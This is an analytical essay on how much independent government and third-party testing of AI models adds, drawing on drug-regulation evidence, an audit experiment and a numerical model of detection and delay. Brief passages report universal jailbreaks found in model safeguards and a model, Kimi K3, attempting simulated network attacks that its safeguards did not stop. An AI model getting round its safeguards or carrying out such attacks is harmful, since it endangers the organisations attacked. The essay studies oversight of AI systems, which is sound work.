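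None of these evaluators works for a government, and a company invited each of them. METR says that while writing its report on the Hugging Face attack, it worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. FDA inspectors, by contrast, don't have to worry about whether a sponsor will invite them back when they visit a clinic.

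## When does a reviewer's finding change what happens?

The FDA can refuse a drug because of what its reviewers find. Most AI testers can only report a flaw, and the developer or another part of the government decides what to do about it. If testers find 60% of a model's serious flaws and the people responsible act on half of the reports, 30% of the flaws get corrected. Acting on every report would raise that to 60%, while finding every flaw but still acting on only half of the reports would raise it to 50%.

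### Aducanumab: an objection the FDA overruled

Aducanumab, sold by Biogen as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. But once the remaining data came in, EMERGE looked positive. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points, or 22%, less than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

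Biogen thought two things explained the difference between the trials. It had changed the protocol partway through, so more patients in EMERGE had received the full high dose for long enough, and a few patients in ENGAGE had declined unusually fast. The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, did not. He objected that Biogen had offered these explanations after seeing the results, and that one trial's success was no reason to set aside the other's failure. He also saw no convincing sign that the patients who lost the most amyloid had declined the least, as they should have if clearing amyloid slowed the disease.

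The FDA put the question to 11 outside advisers in November 2020. Eight voted that EMERGE alone was not strong evidence that the drug worked, one voted that it was, and two were uncertain. When the agency asked whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence given all the other evidence, 10 voted no and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency used accelerated approval, as it had for eteplirsen, on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on that argument.

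Massie's objections still had an effect, because the FDA had published them before the advisers met. Several large hospitals, including the Cleveland Clinic, declined to give the drug. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. The EMA's experts recommended against authorising it in Europe. Few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial the FDA had required. The company said it was shifting resources to other Alzheimer's drugs and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

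Massie was right that the trials had not shown a benefit, but the drug may still have had one. Lecanemab, a later antibody that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. However, about four in ten patients on the high dose of aducanumab had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms, so the drug could harm patients it did not help.

### Do recorded objections predict later trouble?

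Disputes like this are fairly common at the FDA. For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the published files on all 174 new drugs and biological medicines approved from 2011 to 2015. Staff had recorded at least one disagreement for 42 of these products (24%). Most disagreements were about the conditions of approval, such as warnings or follow-up studies, but for 12 drugs, staff disagreed about whether to approve them at all.

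In these disputes, the specialists usually opposed approval. Medical reviewers took part in six disagreements with other disciplines or with managers and opposed approval in five, while statisticians opposed it in three out of four. Office directors took part in five and never opposed approval. These counts make the directors look more lenient than they are, because the sample contains only approved drugs and so leaves out any drug that a director rejected after siding with a worried statistician.

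A reviewer who is outvoted can still change the terms of approval. Of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute, 11 came with a required follow-up study or a plan for managing the drug's risks. The value of these conditions depends on enforcement, and companies have often been slow to complete the studies they promised.

The disputed drugs were less likely than the others to face safety actions after approval, although you might expect the opposite if the dissenters were right. Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, followed the same 174 drugs and counted new or stronger warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals for safety reasons. At least one of these affected 38.1% of the drugs with a recorded disagreement and 62.1% of the others.

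The researchers suggest that disagreement led the FDA to deal with risks in advance. This fits the finding that about 48% of the disputed drugs had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 31% of the others. But a drug that already has the strongest warning has less room for a new one, so there would be fewer later actions even if the early warning protected nobody. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of drug. And counting safety actions doesn't address the main complaint against aducanumab, which was that it might not work.

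An AI tester has no comparable place to record a dissent. If a CAISI scientist thinks a model is too dangerous to release and a senior official disagrees, the public is unlikely to find out. MacGregor and colleagues worried that disagreements among FDA staff could become hidden too, because of the agency's move from separate reviews by each discipline to a single integrated review.

### When withholding a result pays

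A reviewer can also change what a company does before the review begins. Suppose a company gains G by withholding an unfavourable test result, and faces a penalty F if it is caught, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about money will withhold the result only if G is greater than the expected penalty, q × F.

Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by withholding a result that would delay its new model, and the penalty for withholding it is $200 million. Withholding stops being profitable once the chance of a penalty reaches 50/200, or 25%. If a reviewer finds 40% of withheld results and the authorities punish every case found, the expected penalty is $80 million, and the developer would do better to disclose the result. If the authorities punish only half of those cases, the chance of a penalty falls to 20% and the expected penalty to $40 million. The developer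 then gains $10 million on average by withholding the result, even though the reviewer finds just as many withheld results as before.

The penalty could be a fine, but a developer caught hiding a result might also lose customers or face much closer scrutiny of its next model. These losses are hard to estimate and mostly depend on someone outside the government learning what happened, so F is much smaller if the finding stays secret.

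Heavy penalties meant to deter concealment might encourage a developer's staff not to run tests, since the developer can't withhold a result it doesn't have. Drug regulators avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to run trials as well as report the results. Penalties also don't address honest oversights, because the developer doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

### Auditors in Gujarat

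The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. A plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different auditing system. About half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

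Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney smoke). When the researchers had the same chimneys measured independently, 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

The plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the middle of the pollution ranking to the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The experiment combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

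Honest audits worked in Gujarat because plants had reason to fear the regulator, which could close them or have their water and electricity cut off. A related experiment by the same researchers shows how much the threat of penalties matters. The regulator inspected some plants about twice as often as usual, and inspectors recorded more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding. The extra inspections mostly found smaller violations, which rarely led to a penalty.

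Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so, as in the reformed audits, the developer doesn't pay the government tester. But the developer still decides whether UK AISI gets a model, and it chooses the private testers whose results appear in its system card. Developers have also selected the evaluators now embedded in their offices. A government could copy more of the Gujarat design by keeping a list of qualified testers, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund. The repeat measurements would be much easier than in a factory, because a second team could rerun a sample of the tests within days. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few teams can test for the most specialised dangers.

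### What governments can require

The three main governments with AI testing bodies differ most in what happens if a developer refuses to cooperate.

| | Must a developer give access to a model? | Can the government restrict the model? | Largest specific penalty for refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Only through other laws, such as export controls | None |
| Britain | No | No power designed for this | None |
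| European Union | Yes, if the European Commission demands it for an evaluation | Yes | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

President Trump's executive order could not have made American testing compulsory by itself. A permit system would need a basis in an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order invokes neither, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that the administration could try to force companies to comply through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence.

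In practice the government has had more influence than this suggests. Two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. The government gave the go-ahead for the wide release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's treatment in mind, and that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank leans left and is hostile to the administration, but the libertarian Cato Institute reached much the same conclusion.

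The public has seen no finding on GPT-5.6, so nobody outside the process can tell whether a test result prompted the government's request to OpenAI. The usual risk with testing is that nobody acts on the findings, but here the government may have acted without one. If officials restrict models for reasons unrelated to the tests, a developer gains little by making its model safer, because a good result may not help it.

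Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework covers only closed models, so it does not address China's advanced open ones. Their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American security review anyway. But a finding is most urgent just before an open model is released, because no government can recall the copies afterwards.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Once in government, it considered turning the developers' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties, then postponed the bill. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. When Anthropic declined to provide Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, UK AISI had no legal power to make it do so.

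The argument for compulsory testing in Britain is that access would no longer depend on a company's goodwill or a request from Washington. The main objection is that Britain's power to enforce it would be limited. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might respond by delaying the model's British release or handing over only the legal minimum. UK AISI's best results in 2025 relied on help that would be hard to specify in law, such as weekly meetings and a list of weaknesses the developer already knew about. Willing developers could still give more than the law required, so a legal duty to provide the model would matter most for unwilling ones.

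The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale before 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are inadequate, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or more direct access, including to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

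For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. With a fine that large, the developer in the earlier example, who stood to gain $50 million, would lose money on average by withholding once the chance of being caught passed about 8%. But the Commission won't necessarily impose the maximum, and a developer may doubt that it would.

The EU's powers are less useful for preventing a dangerous release. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before it goes on sale, so an evaluation may come months later. The act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. De Mooy considers such a threshold useful for screening but a poor measure of danger, because later training that needs little computing can greatly change what a model can do.

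### CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He said its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

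Five months later, the pause had apparently not ended. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people quoted in the story feared political interference with its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

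The centre has still published some work, though. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and NIST's list of updates also includes a later one of GLM-5.3 and draft guidance on how to run evaluations. The most recent assessment of an American model on the list is a joint test with the British from before June 2025, when the institute became CAISI. All the model evaluations listed since then are of Chinese models, so readers can't tell from the list what the pause held back.

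A public report can inform people about a model's abilities and safeguards before its planned release. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for letting the public download it. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

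Neither government could make Moonshot change anything. But a company with a small, poorly defended network could learn from the report that a freely available model would soon be able to break in, and could fix its systems. A secret report would have been much less useful, since the people best placed to act on it were outside government.

### How much should stay secret?

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Testers need to keep their test questions private, along with any jailbreak the developer has not yet blocked. In areas such as nuclear weapons, even a list of what they tested for could help an attacker.

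Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. A company that expects every weakness to reach the press or its rivals has good reason to give testers as little as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't have given the two institutes so much inside help in 2025 without some assurance of confidentiality. But this argument depends on testing being voluntary, because a government that can compel disclosure has less need to promise confidentiality. A drug sponsor, for example, has to send the FDA its full results, knowing that the agency will publish much of its review if it approves the drug.

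The American government has kept the framework itself secret, along with test questions and unpatched flaws. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI may lose early access to models under a rule it can't read.

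Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded with 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The Federation of American Scientists is more worried about mistakes. It objects that nobody outside the NSA checks the agency's decisions, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive new models early. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a power company, say, could work out whether it qualifies. Early access lets a company find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same model, so a bad choice of partners could leave important systems exposed.

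Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives early access to his own party's national committee but not to the other party's, or who holds back a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some details classified. She compares AI with encryption, where export rules stated which key lengths required a licence while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review without publishing the tests. She also wants them to report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Under her proposal, if the government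 restricted a model, it would have to announce this promptly, give the legal basis and let the developer appeal. If the time limit for a review passed without a decision, the developer could release the model.

The hardest findings to publish are serious flaws that the developer has not fixed, since announcing them could cause the harm that the testing was meant to prevent. Software security researchers commonly tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The deadline gives the company a reason to act quickly. AI testers could do something similar for most jailbreaks, with longer delays for flaws involving biological and nuclear weapons. Some details of those flaws should probably never be public.

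## How large is the added value in numbers?

A review prevents harm only if four things happen in turn, so its value is the product of their chances and the harm avoided, less the costs:

value = P(flaw) × P(missed or withheld) × P(found) × P(acted on) × harm avoided − costs

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. P(found), for example, is the probability that the reviewer finds a flaw the developer missed, and such flaws are usually harder to find than the average flaw. The drawbacks are the testers' pay, the delay to useful models and the false alarms.

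Finding a flaw before release usually prevents only part of the harm it could do. If a user would have reported the flaw a month after release and the developer would have fixed it the next day, finding it before release prevents about a month of harm.

### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented and are not an estimate of what CAISI or UK AISI achieves. Suppose 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and the developer misses or withholds 30% of those flaws. A weak review finds 20% of the flaws that remain, and half of its findings change the release. It prevents a flawed release for 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006 of new models, or six in 1,000. A strong review finds 50% of the remaining flaws, and 80% of its findings change the release, so it prevents 24 in 1,000.

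| Out of 1,000 releases | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a serious flaw | 200 | 200 |
| Developer misses or withholds it | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewer finds it | 12 | 30 |
| Finding changes the release | 6 | 24 |
| Flawed model comes out anyway | 54 | 36 |

A government that reviewed 50 models a year would prevent one flawed release about every three years with the weak review and slightly more than one a year with the strong review.

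### Which number matters most?

Halving any of the four chances halves the result, but some chances are more uncertain than others. The ranges in the next table are deliberately wide guesses. Each row changes one chance and keeps the others at the weak review's values.

| Chance | Weak review | Range | Flawed releases averted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has a serious flaw | 20% | 5% to 50% | 1.5 to 15 |
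| Developer misses or withholds it | 30% | 10% to 60% | 2 to 12 |
| Reviewer finds it | 20% | 5% to 60% | 1.5 to 18 |
| Finding changes the release | 50% | 20% to 90% | 2.4 to 11 |

The review averts one flawed release in 20,000 if all four chances are at the bottom of their ranges, and 162 in 1,000 if all four are at the top. The four guesses are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the result has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.4 and 22 in 1,000, which is still a 60-fold range.

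When deciding what to fund, a government should give more weight to how much each part of the process could improve. Perfect detection would raise the weak review's six averted releases to 30, while perfect follow-up would raise them only to 12. Better testing by developers would do as much as perfect detection. If developers missed 15% of serious flaws instead of 30%, 30 fewer flawed models would reach the reviewer, although the reviewer would then avert three releases instead of six. A regulator that could get developers to miss half as many flaws should probably do that before hiring more testers.

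The size of the harm avoided is more uncertain than any of the four chances. One flaw might lead to a hack that costs a few companies a million dollars each to clean up, while another might help someone start an epidemic.

### When does a month's delay pay for itself?

The executive order asks developers for at most 30 days' access, so a month is a reasonable figure for a long delay. There seems to be no published estimate of what that month would cost, so the figure used here is an assumption of $100 million per model, counting both the developer's losses and the benefits that users go without.

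If all 1,000 models wait a month and the review averts six flawed releases, the harm avoided each time must average at least $16.7 billion to justify the delays. That is 167 (1/0.006) times the assumed cost of one delay. For the strong review, the minimum is about $4.2 billion. The testers' pay hardly affects these figures, since CAISI's annual budget is a tenth of the cost of one delay.

Few ordinary software flaws do $16.7 billion of damage, but the average could be that high if a small share of flaws were catastrophic. If one flaw in 100 led to a $2 trillion disaster and the other 99 did no damage, the average would be $20 billion and the weak review would just about pay for itself. On these numbers, the case for making every model wait a month depends almost entirely on rare disasters.

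The developer's lost sales are a poor measure of what society loses. Many customers will keep paying for the old model or switch to a rival for a month. But people who defend computer systems have to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws in those systems.

The wait may be shorter than a month. Developers run their own final tests in the same weeks, so a government that got the model early enough might delay the release by only a week or not at all. The main drawback would then be false alarms. In the example, 940 of the 1,000 models have no unfixed serious flaw. Suppose the reviewer wrongly reports a serious flaw in 5% of these, or 47 models, and people act on false alarms as often as on real findings. The weak review would then hold up about 24 sound models along with the six flawed ones.

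The table shows how much harm each averted release must prevent for the review to cover its costs, if each alarm someone acts on adds a month's delay.

| Routine wait for every model | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| One week | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| One month | $17.2 billion | $4.4 billion |

Removing the routine wait lowers the required harm for the weak review about 35-fold, more than any plausible improvement in detection could. So it matters a great deal whether developers hand over a model while they are still testing it or only once it is ready to sell.

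The closest real example of a costly false alarm may be the suspension of Claude Fable 5. If Amazon's jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, customers needlessly lost the model for 19 days, which cost about $63 million at the price assumed above. However, officials would not call it a false alarm, and the warning came from Amazon, not from a government tester.

Frequent false alarms also make a clean result less informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how often a test finds a problem in unsafe models with how often it finds one in safe models. If the figures are 90% and 10%, a safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to get a clean result. If the test flags 90% of both, a clean result is equally likely from either and doesn't help tell them apart. When a team reports that it broke nine models in ten, readers therefore also need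 to know how often its test flags safe models.

### Where the numbers could come from

Drug figures can help estimate the four chances, but each figure has a bias. Estimates of how often a product has a serious flaw depend heavily on what counts as "serious". *How safe are new drugs?* counts 528 drugs with new active ingredients that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, of which 22 (4.2%) later left the market, nearly all for safety reasons. Under Downing's broader definition of a safety event, 32% of new American drugs had one. Among the cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 3.8% were withdrawn for safety reasons and 69% had a safety action of any kind.

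All of these figures leave out flaws that the regulator caught before approval, which makes them too low for this purpose, but they also include harms that no trial could have revealed, which has the opposite effect. The FDA's 50% rejection rate for first applications is probably too high, because it includes drugs whose only fault was weak evidence.

AI has the same problem of definition. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so if any universal jailbreak counts as a serious flaw, both P(flaw) and the institute's detection probability are close to 100%. The average harm per flaw must then be far smaller, since many models with such jailbreaks have been sold without an obvious disaster. An estimate is therefore meaningful only if the chance of a flaw and the harm per flaw are based on the same definition.

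Two figures from drug regulation measure how often companies withhold or misreport bad news, but not how often they miss flaws by mistake. Of 74 antidepressant trials, 33 had unfavorable results that the sponsors left unpublished or presented as successes. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examines the letters the FDA sends when an application is too incomplete to review. Companies publicly disclosed 16% of these letters and 5% of the FDA's reasons, even though the researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure. Both figures overstate what a drug reviewer misses, because the FDA already had the trials and had written the letters itself. They may be a better guide to what an AI tester misses when they see only the system card. No AI developer has published a count of the serious flaws it missed.

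The evidence is weakest for detection probability, the chance that an independent check catches a flaw when there is one. Reanalysis may have caught a problem in about one in 18 new drug applications, which is too low an estimate because it counts applications that had no flaws. Among published reanalyses of trials, 35% changed the trial's conclusion, but that figure is probably too high because researchers tend to recheck trials they already doubt.

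AI testers could measure how often they catch problems much more easily than drug reviewers can. They could build a model with a known dangerous ability or a planted flaw, give it to a team that doesn't know what is wrong with it, and count how often the team finds the problem. Kaur calls such a model a positive control, and says that laboratories routinely build them but almost none report how often their tests catch the problem.

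*New drug submissions in Canada* provides evidence on how likely a finding is to change a release. It covers 272 drugs that Canada's regulator considered from late 2015 to 2022. In 11 cases the regulator found gaps in the data that would have prevented approval, and the company withdrew its application. This suggests that companies nearly always give way to a serious finding, but the regulator could have refused approval anyway. The American review of AI models is voluntary, so the Canadian cases are too optimistic a guide to what AI developers would do. The published AI cases are also too optimistic, because developers chose which fixes to announce.

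The public evidence on AI consists of a few selected cases of action taken in response to testing and one very broad measure of flaws. There are no usable public figures for what developers miss, how likely testing is to find a flaw, how much harm it avoids or the cost of delay.

### Two testers can miss the same flaws

A reviewer's overall success rate is a poor guide to what it adds. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find and half are hard. The developer finds 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, so it misses 30% overall, as in the illustration. A reviewer with similar methods finds 60% of the easy flaws and 15% of the hard ones, or 37.5% of all flaws. But it finds only 19% of the flaws the developer missed, because more than nine in ten of them are hard.

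Suppose another reviewer has the opposite strengths and finds 15% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones. Its overall rate is also 37.5%, but it finds 56% of the flaws the developer missed. It is three times as useful as the first reviewer, a difference that their overall scores don't show.

The classic evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification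 and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Some of these shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Students from both universities made the shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

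Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations. One is that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another is that ordinary testing removes the mistakes only one person would make and leaves those many people share. If so, the flaws that remain after a developer's own tests are the kind a similar team would also miss. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

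Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They got 48 working programs from tools made by different companies, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required. Evaluators increasingly use AI agents to look for flaws, and two teams with different agents may still miss the same ones.

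Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the failures. Voting did not catch mistakes that most of a group shared.

A reviewer who works differently can add more. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security software, compares AI models with the company's own scanner, which checks code against fixed rules. In one set of results, Claude Opus 4.6 found every database-injection flaw on the scanner's list but none of the flaws involving insecure connections. The comparison shows that the AI model and the scanner miss different things, but it can't show which is better overall because the company used the scanner to define the list.

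Drug regulators provide a rough measure of overlap between government reviewers. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* identifies 53 new medicines that received a safety warning or left the market in at least one of four countries. The French regulator had issued warnings about 50 of them, so the British, Dutch and Spanish regulators together added only three. The Spanish regulator had issued warnings about 21, so the other three added 32. Extra reviewers can therefore add very little or a great deal, depending on how much the first one catches. Because these figures count official warnings and the regulators share evidence, the figures don't measure what each regulator would have discovered alone.

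### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

The overlap between the flaws two testers find can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a developer finds 40 flaws in a model and the government finds 10, eight of which the developer also found. If the developer has found the same share of all the flaws, 80%, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two testers have found 42 different flaws between them, so about eight remain undiscovered.

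The estimate is rough because the counts are small. Chapman's standard correction for small counts gives 41 × 11/9 − 1, or about 49 flaws in total. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 61, so there could be anywhere from zero to 19 unseen flaws.

Shared blind spots make the true number higher than the estimate. If the model had 20 more flaws that neither team's methods could find, 28 would remain unseen, and the three counts would be the same. The estimate can also be much too high if the developer tells the testers which flaws it knows about, as Anthropic did in 2025. If that reduced the overlap in the example from eight flaws to two, the formula would give a total of 200. A government that wants a fair estimate therefore needs at least one team that hasn't seen the developer's list.

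Software engineers have used the method for code inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, warn that it underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience, which AI testers do not yet have.

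*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from all of them. In a live system whose logging components broke down during each run, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in simulations where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one record could never show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so a user could not have told from the result that the method had failed.

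Theodoro also found that the estimates got worse when records of the same action were hard to match. AI testers would face this problem too, because two jailbreaks can look different but exploit the same weakness. The method needs only three counts, which a developer and a government could publish without revealing how any of the flaws work, but so far they haven't.

### Deterrence, warnings and false reassurance

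The formula leaves out the effect of testing on developers' own work. Suppose the prospect of a government test makes them more careful, so that they miss 25% of serious flaws instead of 30%. Only 50 flawed models in 1,000 then reach the reviewer, and the weak review stops five of them. As a result, 15 fewer flawed models are released than without any review, although the reviewer's findings account for only five of the 15. This deterrence requires a real chance of a penalty, which voluntary testing mostly lacks.

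Developers might instead relax because they expect the government to check their work. If they began missing more than a third of serious flaws, up from 30%, they would release more models with serious flaws under the weak review than with no review at all. The strong review would still reduce the number of such releases until developers missed half.

Governments can also use findings that the developer ignores. The weak review produces six such findings per 1,000 releases. If officials warned hospitals and power companies about them, and the warnings cut the resulting harm by a third, that would be worth as much as averting two more flawed releases. A test that finds no flaw can also be useful, because the government learns from it how fast abilities such as hacking are improving. This information may well be worth more than the six averted releases, but its value is very hard to quantify.

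False reassurance can offset this benefit. After the weak review, 48 flawed models in 1,000 get a clean report. Customers may trust those models more than they would have without a test, and give them access to more sensitive systems. If this makes the harm from each of the 48 models 12.5% worse, it cancels the benefit of the six averted releases. The strong review gives only 30 flawed models a clean report, so the harm from each would have to be 80% worse to cancel that review's benefit.

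A clean report from a weak review should hardly change anyone's mind. Before the review, the chance that a model has an unfixed serious flaw is 6%. After a clean result it is 5.1%, or 3.3% if the review was strong. Kaur gives a rule for deciding whether to release a model, based on how bad an unsafe release would be compared with an unnecessary delay. At 6%, the developer should release the model if an unsafe release would be less than about 16 times as bad as the delay. At 5.1%, the limit rises to about 19. The weak review's clean result should therefore change the decision only for someone who thinks an unsafe release would be between 16 and 19 times as bad as a delay. For the strong review, the range is 16 to 30.

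Developers have a reason to present clean results as stronger evidence than they are. Anthropic cited the thousands of hours that testers had spent on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but readers could not judge how reassuring this was without knowing how likely those testers were to find one if it existed.
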